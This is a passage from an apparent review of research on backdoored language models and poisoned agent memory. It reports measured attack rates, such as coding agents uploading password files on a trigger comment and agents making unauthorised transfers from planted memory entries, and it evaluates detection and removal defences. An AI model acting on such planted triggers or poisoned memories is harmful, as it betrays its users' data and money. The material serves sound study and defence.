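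Zhan and colleagues tested agents that repair software. Their backdoor made the agent upload a file of passwords when a certain comment appeared in the code it was reading. After planting the backdoor, they trained the models as a developer unaware of it would, first fine-tuning on successful repairs and then using reinforcement learning that rewarded solved tasks. They also tested a version that the attacker had trained further before release to make the backdoor last. The table shows how often the agent sent the malicious command when the trigger comment was present.

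| Model | Ordinary backdoor: before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor: after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all the weakening of the backdoors happened during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. This may be partly because fine-tuning ran for 3,000 updates and reinforcement learning for 150 steps. Zhan and colleagues also cite *Malice in Agentland*, a 2025 study by Boisvert and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged. A plausible explanation is that the trigger never appears in these tasks, so the agent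 never sends the malicious command and can't be penalized for it.

Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so one percentage point is one case. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the rise would happen again.

The backdoor in the largest model was also easy to notice because planting it cut the share of standard programming tasks the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who compared that score with the original model's would probably reject the backdoored model, so it would fail the acceptance condition.

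These results show no simple relation between a model's size and how long its backdoor lasts. The 7-billion-parameter model kept more of its backdoor than either the smaller or the larger model. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts, but saw no clear effect of size on the other three attacks. *Sleeper Agents* found the most persistence in the largest models, though it used a different model family and different backdoors. There is better evidence that a backdoor's initial strength matters. When Zhan and colleagues varied that strength and held the relation between the gradients roughly constant, the weakest backdoors had a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning, and the strongest had rates of up to 95%.

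### One poisoned observation and many later tasks

A test of whether poison persists in an agent's memory has to let the agent keep working. Yang and colleagues designed MemoryDojo to do this. It contains 155 trajectories, each a sequence of 3 to 60 tasks that the agent performs in separate sessions with one shared memory. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking or messaging. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from one of these areas, and in 31 they come from all four. The other 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of harmless conversations.

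In their main tests, Yang and colleagues append malicious text to one tool output during the agent's first task and do not interfere again. The attacker's goal might be to make the agent send a certain e-mail, transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel. The researchers check whether the memory contains the poison after the first session, whether the agent retrieves it in each later session, and whether the agent then does what the attacker wanted.

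One of the five memory systems they tested, A-MEM, saves each session as a note, links it to related notes and fetches five notes for a new task. With texts that nobody had tuned to the memory system, and GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model, A-MEM stored the poison in 98.9% of runs and retrieved it in 89.8% of later tasks. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in 21.0% of later tasks, or in 23.4% of those for which it had retrieved the poison:

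0.898 × 0.234 ≈ 0.210

The agent obeyed the malicious text in only 25.3% of runs during the session where it first read it, but in 45.7% of runs during at least one later session. So in at least a fifth of all runs, the agent did not obey at first but did later.

The storage and retrieval rates should be read with some caution because a language model judged whether a memory contained the poison, and it counted rewordings and fragments as well as exact copies. A fragment may no longer contain a usable instruction, which could partly explain why agents retrieved the poison more often than they acted on it.

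The poisoned note was also easy to retrieve because the memory was nearly empty. A-MEM starts with no notes and adds one per session, so it holds at most five before each of tasks 2 to 6, which make up about 58% of all later tasks in the single-area trajectories. If A-MEM fills all five places in the prompt, it will return the poisoned note for each of these tasks, whether or not the note is relevant.

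The other systems show that storing the poison does not settle what happens later.

| System | What it keeps | Runs in which it stored the poison | Later tasks with poison retrieved | Later tasks acted on | Runs affected later at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on sessions | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and their relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
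| Letta | A core memory that is always in the prompt, and searchable archives | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted from sessions | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the sessions they came from | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Mem0 often dropped the poison when it extracted facts. Graphiti usually kept it but rarely returned it. In one banking run, Graphiti had saved the malicious text word for word in its record of the session, but its search returned only facts about relations, which left out the instruction. Memora can return the poison even when the fact it retrieves is harmless, because it may then follow the link from that fact to the poisoned session it came from.

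Poison affected far fewer runs with Letta than with A-MEM, but Letta's share of affected tasks was almost as large as its share of affected runs. If the affected runs were of average length, the Letta agent obeyed the poisoned instruction in about nine out of ten later tasks in those runs, compared with fewer than half for A-MEM. This fits Letta's design, because an instruction that reaches the core memory is in the prompt for every task.

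How often the agent acts on the poison also depends on its model. When the malicious texts were tuned to Letta, GPT-5.6 Luna acted on the poison in 46.3% of later tasks, compared with 4.9% for the older GPT-5.4-mini. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta supplied the poison for every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15.1% of them.

### Entries that stay and copies that spread

Poison can be present in a later session because the original entry is still there or because the agent has made new entries from it. Yang and colleagues call the first case persistence and the second propagation, though elsewhere in the field "persistence" covers both. They compare the memory before and after the first session and treat every entry that gained poison then as an original. They count any other entry that contains poison as a copy, including an old, harmless entry that the system later rewrote.

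A copy of the poison can arise when the agent retrieves the original and sends the e-mail the attacker wanted. The record of that session shows the agent sending the e-mail, and the memory system may save this as something the agent normally does. The record leaves out the retrieved text, so an agent that retrieves the poison but neither mentions it nor acts on it creates no copy this way.

For A-MEM, the sessions in which the agent retrieved any poison divide as follows:

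- **Originals only:** 60.3%
- **Copies only:** 8.0%
- **Both:** 31.7%

Most retrieved poison was therefore the original entry, but copies were present in about 40% of these sessions. In 8.0%, the poison reached the agent only through copies.

Copies became more common when Yang and colleagues improved the attack. They had a language model revise the malicious text in a separate test environment, using a description of the memory system and the results of earlier attempts. With A-MEM, the storage and retrieval rates hardly changed, but the share of later tasks in which the agent obeyed rose from 21.0% to 44.0%. Copies were now present in 62.8% of the sessions with poison. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same instruction make it look like an established practice. But an agent that obeys more often also leaves more records of having done so, and the experiment doesn't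 separate the two explanations.

### Starting with about 50 harmless sessions

An agent that someone has used for months will already have entries in its memory. In the last 31 trajectories, Yang and colleagues filled the memory with recorded conversations between a user and an assistant, averaging 48 sessions, before starting the tasks. These results should be compared with those from the same mixed tasks without that history. The arrows in the table show the change when the history is added.

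| System | Later tasks with poison retrieved | Later tasks acted on | Runs affected later at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

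With the history, the agents acted on the poison in between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. The agent with Memora still did so at least once in 45.2% of runs, and a single unauthorised bank transfer may be all the attacker needs. The per-run figure is much higher because each run has about 21 later tasks, and in an affected run the agent with Memora acted on the poison in only two or three of them.

The runs with the harmless history probably used the improved malicious texts, though the paper doesn't specify. The percentages fit 124 runs, one for each combination of 31 trajectories and four aims, whereas the tests with untuned texts used two runs per trajectory. Yang and colleagues also describe Letta as the system that previously had the highest rate of influence on later tasks, which was true only with the improved texts. The difference between A-MEM's 4.7% and the 21.0% from the single-area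 tests therefore shouldn't be credited to the harmless history.

On that reading, A-MEM's rate fell from 44.0% to 8.2% when the tasks came from four areas instead of one, and from 8.2% to 4.7% when the history was added, so most of the drop came from the change of tasks. An instruction about e-mail, for example, has little to do with comparing rental cars. A-MEM's agent followed the poisoned instruction in 22.3% of later tasks from the same area as the poison, but in only 3.5% of the others.

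For A-MEM and Memora, the history weakened the attack almost entirely by making the agent retrieve the poisoned entry less often, as other entries filled the prompt instead. Once the agent had retrieved the poison, it obeyed about as often as before, in roughly 12% of cases. With Letta, the agent never obeyed, even in the few tasks where it retrieved the poison. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories affect what Letta promotes to its core memory and how it summarises new material.

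### Does harmless data dilute the poison?

These results seem to contradict the finding that clean text hardly protects a model during training. The comparison depends on whether the clean data comes before, with or after the poison.

| When the harmless data arrives | Poison in training | Poison in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Pythia learned the backdoor equally well early and late in its pre-training | The harmless history cut retrieval by at least 40% in all five systems |
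| With the poison | A hundredfold increase in other examples hardly changed the number of poisoned ones needed | More harmless questions more than halved MINJA's attack rate on one dataset but left it high on two others |
| After | Fine-tuning and alignment training weakened most ordinary backdoors | Influence faded over later sessions in four of five systems |

Harmless data that comes before or alongside the poison can therefore dilute it in an agent's memory, but has done little to weaken it in training. Harmless data that comes later tends to weaken the poison in both cases.

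The first two rows probably differ because the two kinds of poison take effect in different ways. The prompt has room for only a few memory entries, so a better match can displace a poisoned one, whereas training on ordinary text doesn't change the rule the model has learned about the trigger.

The measurements also differ, because researchers test a backdoored model on inputs that contain the trigger, while MemoryDojo counts every later task, including many for which the poison is irrelevant. A backdoored model's attack success rate would also be very low if researchers measured it over ordinary prompts. MemoryDojo's fall in retrieval is real, because both sets of runs use the same tasks, but its low absolute rates are weak evidence about a task that closely matches the poison.

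*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports much less protection from existing memories. The agents started with memories they had built up over a harmless five-day working week, but still stored the malicious text in 98% of cases on average. With models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, they retrieved it in about 94% of cases, and across all agents and models the attack took effect in 60%. A working week may leave fewer competing entries than the other study's 50 or so conversations, and the attacks and tasks were different, so the two studies can't establish a rate of dilution. Together they suggest that a full memory is an unreliable defence.

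Time also protects some agents less than others, and a poisoned core memory doesn't fade just because the agent has done other work since. In MemoryDojo's mixed trajectories without the history, agents obeyed less often more than thirty sessions after the poisoning than in the first ten, except with Letta, where the rate stayed at about 15%.

### False memories that wait

Low influence on unrelated tasks can help an attacker, because nobody notices the poison until a relevant task comes up. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which an assistant picks up a false memory about the user from a document or web page. A false memory that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, for example, has no visible effect until the user goes shopping.

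The researchers measured the three stages separately on six models. For the later stages, they placed the false memory among harmless ones themselves, so that even models that rarely stored such memories faced enough tests. A separate language model then chose which memories to retrieve. Half of the later requests were related to the false memory. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six models.

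| Kind of false memory and later request | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| About preferences or beliefs, related request | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| About preferences or beliefs, unrelated request | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| About how to carry out tasks, related request | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| About how to carry out tasks, unrelated request | 13–18% | 6–17% |

The false memory stays dormant during unrelated requests and takes effect when the user raises its subject. The attacker doesn't set a date or a trigger word. If an assistant put all its memories into every prompt, the false one would always be present and would stay dormant only if the model ignored it.

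The headline range of 60% to 89% in *Hidden in Memory* covers only related requests about tasks for which the assistant had retrieved the memory. The conference abstract describes this range as a share of successful injections, which would be a stronger claim than the results support. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined all three stages, the attack succeeded for 41.0% to 73.9% of related requests about preferences and beliefs and 3.0% to 66.0% of those about tasks. It succeeded for at most 5% of unrelated requests.

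Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for the very low end of that range. When it managed its own memory, it stored only 6.5% of the false memories about tasks, while GPT-5.4 stored 97.0%. Its resistance came almost entirely from not storing them, because once such a memory was in place and retrieved for a related request, Claude acted on it in 60% of cases.

This study shows that a false memory can stay inactive during one conversation and take effect in another. It doesn't show how long the memory would last, because the assistant did not go through a long series of sessions that might have reworded, merged or deleted it. MemoryDojo tests how long memories last across such a series, using instructions instead of false facts about the user.

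### Gradual change

Poison can also take effect gradually. For example, a support agent might save slightly more generous refunds as precedents over many sessions, with no single step looking wrong. Dash and colleagues add that later steps in a saved procedure may come to depend on a harmful step, which would make that step harder to remove.

There is less evidence on slow drift than on single poisoned entries. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes work with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary on 2,614 simulated attack trajectories. They compared four kinds of attack, two of which, slow drift and backdoor triggers, could escape tests that looked at one step at a time and became visible only in later interactions. This is evidence that drift can be hard to detect, but the article doesn't report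 how often it succeeds.

*DriftGuard* (2026) presents stealthy, long-term poisoning as a later development than attacks that relied on a single crafted record. It tries to measure how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour. This is difficult when the change is gradual, because an agent's behaviour also shifts through legitimate use. Also, if several memories each affect its decisions slightly, removing any one may make no visible difference.

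## Finding and removing the poison

Someone who suspects poison usually doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's aim, and may not know whether an attack has happened. They need a pattern that separates poison from ordinary data, or hidden behaviour from ordinary behaviour. Researchers found several such patterns in image classifiers and have looked for similar ones in language models and agent memory. Each depends on an assumption about the attacker, and defences have often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

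### Poison that stands apart from ordinary data

Suppose an attacker adds stop signs with a yellow sticker to the training data and labels them "speed limit". The images with that label then fall into two groups. The network recognises the real speed-limit signs by their digits and the others by the sticker. Tran, Li and Madry used this difference in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The defender trains a network on the suspect data and collects the inner-layer features f(x) for every image x with a given label. The defender then finds the direction v in which these features vary most, and gives each image a score:

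score(x) = ((f(x) − μ) · v)²

Here μ is the average of the features for that label. If the poisoned images form a distinct group, v tends to point from one group to the other. There are fewer poisoned images than clean ones, so they lie further from the average and get higher scores. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed a related method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). The method splits the images with each label into two clusters by their features, and the defender inspects a cluster that is unusually small or clearly separate from the other.

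Both methods search the training data, so they can't help a user who has downloaded a finished network, and they can't find a backdoor that the attacker added by editing the weights directly. They can also flag harmless images, since photographs of signs at night may form a separate cluster. They can miss a handful of poisoned images, which may have too little influence on v to show up. Abbasi and colleagues find that such filters work against many attacks that use wrong labels and small patches.

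AgentPoison seems easy to detect with this kind of defence, because it pushes triggered requests and poisoned keys into a tight cluster away from the clean ones. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) suggests screening the embeddings of memory entries for anomalies. This screening could also flag legitimate memories, for example when a user takes up sailing and produces entries unlike anything already in the store.

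In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that rejects unusually novel memory entries. Their benchmark contains 1,227 cases of poisoned agent memory, which they ran on ten language models. Agents gave the attacker's intended response in 62.55% of cases without a defence and 43.39% with the filter. The filter hardly helped against single, openly harmful entries, lowering the rate from 45.37% to 41.07%.

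They also tried rejecting text with high perplexity, which should catch gibberish. This lowered the attack rate only to 58.64%, while accuracy without any poison fell from 94.40% to 61.28%. A version they adapted to the benchmark had an attack rate of 30.47% and an accuracy of 93.15%, so the defense depends heavily on its settings.

In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for anomalies in the entries' metadata instead of their content. They assume that an attacker controls a few user accounts or a data feed and adds several entries in a coordinated way. A single poisoned e-mail would presumably leave no sign of coordination.

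### Triggers as short cuts to one answer

To make a network classify arbitrary road signs as warning signs, someone would normally have to change the pictures a great deal. If the network has a backdoor with "speed limit" as its target, a small sticker is enough to get that label. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) built *Neural Cleanse* on this difference. The defender needs the finished network and some clean images, but not the training data:

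1. The defender picks a label t and looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m that make the network assign every image to t. Each entry of the mask lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the pattern replaces one pixel, so the changed image is x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.
2. To keep the mask small, the defender minimises Σ L(F(x′), t) + λ · |m|, summed over the clean images. Here |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, and λ sets how much a small mask matters.
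3. The defender repeats the search for every label.
4. The defender flags any label whose mask is much smaller than the others.

Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 84. The median is 71, and the median distance from it is 7. Multiplying this distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 10.4. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is more than 2 times this amount below the median. It flags the label with the smallest mask, which is 5.7 times this amount below, but not the next smallest, which is only 1.1 times below.

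The pattern found for the flagged label approximates the trigger. The defender can add this pattern to clean images, keep their correct labels, and train the network further on these images until it ignores the pattern.

This procedure assumes that the trigger is small and leads to one label. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) point out in *BaDExpert* that such methods often fail when the trigger transforms the whole image, for example by warping it slightly. Abbasi and colleagues say that triggers that differ from one image to the next also cause difficulty. In the *BadNets* attack that makes the model read each marked digit as the next one, no single small change moves images from all the other labels to one label, so comparing mask sizes may not reveal the backdoor.

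For a language model, the defender would have to repeat the search for every possible output. The vocabulary alone often has more than 32,000 tokens, and the attacker's output may also be a whole sentence or program. Searching for the trigger directly is no easier, since 32,000 tokens can form about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Malware scanners can look for malicious code in a model's files, but a backdoor is part of what the weights have learned (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that needs only the model's files and gets possible triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially readily.

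1. The defender prompts the model with only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
2. The scanner looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It cuts these strings into short sequences of tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and scores its effect.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts. If one of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

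The score in step 3 is

loss(x) = the average over the prompts of γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

The three Greek letters are weights, and a low loss suggests that x is the trigger. Backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the attention term is low when the model gives x little attention while processing the other tokens. The entropy term is low when x makes the model's next tokens unusually predictable. The divergence term is low when x makes the model's normal reply improbable.

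Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, using two behaviours from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed hostile reply and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still get all 13 right about a quarter of the time.

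The scanner selects candidates without requiring any knowledge of the attacker's aim, but its last step depends on what it measures. For the hostile reply, the researchers measured how similar the model's outputs became, and for insecure code they counted security flaws. They suggest that others could add measures for other behaviours. For example, a backdoor that leaks passwords might need its own measure.

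The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often work. In the smallest model, single tokens from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The tests also used fixed triggers, and a grammatical pattern like the one in *Hidden Killer* doesn't have to produce a recurring string. The scanner only detects backdoors, so its user can reject the model but needs another method to repair it.

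### Hidden behaviour in separate neurons

Gu and colleagues had found neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tried to remove such neurons. The defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons by average activity, and removes the least active until accuracy starts to drop. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

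Pruning relies on the backdoor using neurons that the model doesn't need for ordinary images. An attacker who expects pruning can remove those neurons first, train the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then put the unused neurons back. The defender will then prune the unused neurons and leave the backdoor in place. Fine-tuning is meant to weaken this kind of backdoor, since it changes the neurons that the backdoor shares with ordinary classification. But fine-tuning on clean data doesn't always remove the backdoor, as Zhan and colleagues found with their coding agents.

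Xie and colleagues separate the two kinds of behaviour without looking for particular neurons. They make a copy of the suspect network and fine-tune it gently on a few clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy forgets how to classify ordinary images but keeps its backdoor. They also make a second copy that they fine-tune with correct labels, which weakens the backdoor. For each new input, they take the original network's label and compute

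score = second copy's confidence in the label / first copy's confidence in the label

A low score suggests a trigger, because the output of the copy that retains only the backdoor matches the original network's, while the partly repaired copy's output doesn't. In one test with a trigger that warps the image, this method caught more than 97% of marked images with under 1% false alarms. It doesn't depend on the trigger being a small patch, and it worked well against seven attacks designed to evade defences, including one made specifically to defeat it. The defender needs clean images and has to run three networks on every input.

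Researchers have also trained simple classifiers on language models' internal activations to recognise when a backdoor is active. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that this method requires prompts that already activate the backdoor, and a defender is unlikely to have them.

### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker who trains the model, as in *BadNets*, can plant an undetectable backdoor if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. "Undetectable" means that no test that runs in a reasonable time can do noticeably better than guessing at telling the backdoored model from one trained honestly.

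One of their proofs applies to any classifier but assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It uses digital signatures, strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that software can check without the key. The attacker adds a component that reads a message and a signature from tiny details of the input and changes the output if the signature is valid. To find an input on which the model misbehaves, the tester would have to forge a signature, so the proof also assumes that secure signature schemes exist. Someone who inspected the model's internals might still notice the extra component, and the fixed network design in *BadNets* would prevent the attacker from adding it.

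Their other main result holds even when the tester can see the weights and the training data, but it applies to a narrower class of models. These models use random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training fits only the last layer. The attacker trains on honest data in the normal way but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that conceals a secret. With the secret, the attacker can change the model's answer by altering an input slightly. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving "continuous learning with errors", which is hard if certain problems used in modern cryptography are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer under a different assumption.

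The proof for testers with full access doesn't cover deep networks or language models trained in the ordinary way, and neither proof covers attackers who can only poison the data. Detectors can therefore still work against the backdoors used in most experiments. But no general test can certify that an arbitrary model from an untrusted trainer is clean. An undetectable backdoor may be removable, since a user who repeated the training with their own random numbers would get a model without the backdoor.

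### Outvoting the poison

A defender can also limit how much influence a few poisoned items have, without identifying them. Levine and Feizi do this for training data in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups based only on the example's content. The defender trains a separate classifier on each group, and the classifiers vote on every new input.

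A poisoned example enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, and the defender counts a tie as a loss, the result is safe against

r = (n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2, rounded down

poisoned examples. Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a marked stop sign, with 33 for "stop", 12 for "speed limit" and 5 for "warning". Then r = (33 − 12 − 1) / 2 = 10. In the worst case, ten poisoned examples switch ten votes from "stop" to "speed limit", and "stop" still wins by 23 to 22. An eleventh could reverse the result. These figures apply whatever the trigger looks like and however well the attacker knows the defence.

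Each classifier learns from only a fiftieth of the data, so it will usually be less accurate than one trained on everything. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker can add more examples than the limit. Protecting one prediction against 250 poisoned documents would take at least 501 separately trained models, all in agreement, which is impractical for large language models.

Voting takes much less computation at retrieval because it requires no training. RobustRAG, a 2024 method by Chong Xiang and colleagues, gives the language model one retrieved text at a time and combines the answers, for example by keeping the words that enough of them share. If one text in five is poisoned, the answers from the other four can outweigh the poisoned one. But almost all the texts retrieved in the *PoisonedRAG* experiment were malicious, so a vote would have favoured the attacker. Reading texts separately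 also makes it harder to answer questions that require facts from several of them.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, apply a similar idea to agent memory. For each retrieved record, the agent's model works out how that record would lead it to handle the request. The system reduces this reasoning to a chain of things and relations, and measures how far each chain departs from the others:

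divergence of record i = S(chain i, all K chains)

The system drops records whose divergence exceeds a threshold and saves their chains in a separate store of "lessons". Before the agent acts, the system compares the agent's plan with these lessons and prompts the agent to revise any plan that resembles a past error. The table shows the results for AgentPoison's attack on the health-records agent.

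| Model and retriever | Harmful outcome, no defence | Harmful outcome, A-MemGuard | Ordinary accuracy, no defence | Ordinary accuracy, A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 83.0% | 71.3% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% | 12.8% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% | 6.4% | 48.9% | 39.2% |

The abstract claims that A-MemGuard cuts attack success rates by over 95% with minimal loss of utility. On this agent, the attack's retrieval success rate did fall that much, from 100% to between 0% and 2.1%, but the rate of harmful outcomes fell by only 64% to 94%, and ordinary accuracy dropped by about 10 points or more in two of the four cases. So little poison was left after filtering that many of the remaining harmful outcomes may be ordinary mistakes. Such mistakes also made AgentPoison's own end-to-end rates hard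 to interpret. Against MINJA's attack on a question-answering agent, A-MemGuard reduced the success rate from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

The vote works better when more records are retrieved. In one test, retrieving eight records instead of two lowered the rate of harmful outcomes from 42.1% to 4.3%. But in agents without such a vote, Zang and colleagues found that retrieving more records helped the attacker. The difference is that Wei and colleagues assume most of the memory is clean, so additional votes usually come from clean records.

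An attacker who can write many entries can break this assumption. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that floods the store with consistent false entries until they form the majority, and reports that A-MemGuard fails against it. A vote is also impossible with only one record, so the version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check in that case. Even without an attacker, the majority can be out of date. If five old records give a patient's former dose and one gives the new dose, the correct record stands out.

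### Checks at the time of writing

Blocking a poisoned entry before the agent stores it avoids these difficulties at retrieval. Many developers already use prompt-injection detectors, which look for hidden instructions in incoming text. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on MPBench's attacks. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught and the share of harmless texts it wrongly flagged. The "open" attacks contained explicit or conditional commands or conspicuous repetition. The "plausible" ones consisted of false facts, invented past successes and harmful steps in procedures.

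| Detector | All attacks caught | False alarms | Open attacks caught | Plausible attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |

PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters, was the best of the four but caught only 42.50% of the plausible attacks. Its overall detection rate implies that about 60% of the test attacks were open, so it would catch a smaller share of attacks from someone who used only plausible falsehoods. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If one text in 1,000 is poisoned, then among 10,000 texts PromptArmor would catch about 7 of the 10 poisoned ones and flag about 100 harmless ones.

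Dash and colleagues also retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning. PIGuard's detection rate on plausible attacks rose to 46.66%, but it caught slightly fewer of the open ones and raised more false alarms. PromptArmor's overall rate fell to 61.60%. More training is unlikely to solve the problem completely, because a false statement about a company's network policy can look exactly like a true one.

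Gao and colleagues tested ways to check an entry before the agent stores it. They divided their attacks into single harmful entries, groups of entries that are harmful only together, and dormant entries that take effect only in a certain situation. In a grouped attack, separate messages might mention that a company has two servers, that the new one is faster, and what its address is. Each message looks innocent, but together they direct the agent to the attacker's server. The table shows how often the agent gave the response the attacker intended.

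| Defence | All attacks | Single entry | Grouped entries | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check before writing | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Language model as judge before writing | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Lower ranking for unreliable sources | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Several defences combined | 10.70% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

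The consistency check nearly eliminated the single-entry attack, but more than a fifth of the other attacks still succeeded. It reduced accuracy on clean memory by less than one percentage point. A check made when an entry is written to memory can't take into account which other entries will later appear beside it or what the user will ask. The combined defence, which also acts at retrieval, did better on all three kinds of attack.

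### Records of origin and quarantine

If a true entry and a false one look alike, their origins may still distinguish them. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each entry came from, so that the agent can rank entries from untrusted sources lower or quarantine them. A quarantined entry stays in the store, but the agent can't use it until somebody confirms it. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would if the entry were deleted, because the user can restore it. Dash and colleagues also recommend stricter rules about what the agent may save, and summaries that keep trusted and untrusted content apart, but they did not test any of these measures.

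An agent's summary of a poisoned document may look like any other summary, so the record of its origin has to survive rewriting. *MemLineage* (2026) gives each memory entry a cryptographically signed trust label and records which earlier entries it came from. A later check can then trace a summary back to an untrusted document, even if none of the original wording remains. The defence in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* also labels the origin of entries and tracks untrusted input as it spreads, and it adds a check for forged reasoning.

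An entry's origin suggests whether it is true but doesn't prove it. A supplier's e-mail account may have been hacked, and in MINJA the attacker is a legitimate user whose requests would carry a legitimate user's label. Much of an agent's useful memory also comes from outside, so quarantining every fact from an e-mail or web page would block useful facts, such as a supplier's new opening hours, along with the poisoned ones.

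The developer can require confirmation only for values that matter. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes PerMIT, a system that requires approval of the exact value and the tool that will use it. For instance, a user might confirm a new bank account number before a payment but would not have to approve every remembered fact.

### Deleting an entry and retraining a model

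Removing a poisoned example from a training set has no effect on a model that has already learned from it. The developer has to retrain the model without the example, which is extremely expensive for a large language model, or try to weaken the backdoor through further training. Deleting a poisoned entry from an agent's memory takes almost no work, requires no change to the model, and takes effect by the next session.

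Gao and colleagues measured how well removal works when the defender knows which entries are poisoned. They took cases in which the attack had succeeded, removed the poison they had planted from the retrieved entries, and ran the agent again. The response became clean in 95.7% of cases with a single harmful entry and 92.2% with a dormant one. For grouped attacks, removing all the poisoned pieces worked in 88.9% of cases.

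A real defender might search by removing retrieved entries one at a time. Gao and colleagues define the influence of entry i as

Δ_i = d(r, r without i)

Here r is the agent's response and d measures how much it changes. For a pair of entries, they compute

Ω_ij = Δ_i + Δ_j − d(r, r without i and j)

Let d be 1 if the harmful response disappears and 0 if it stays. If the attack needs both entries, removing either one stops it. Then Δ_i and Δ_j are both 1, removing the two together also gives 1, and Ω is 1. If the two entries are copies of the same false claim, removing either one changes nothing. Then Δ_i and Δ_j are both 0, removing the two together gives 1, and Ω is −1. A search that removes only one entry at a time would miss both copies. Checking pairs takes longer, since 20 retrieved entries form 190 pairs, and it would still miss a claim stored in three copies. The defender must also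 have noticed a harmful response before starting the search.

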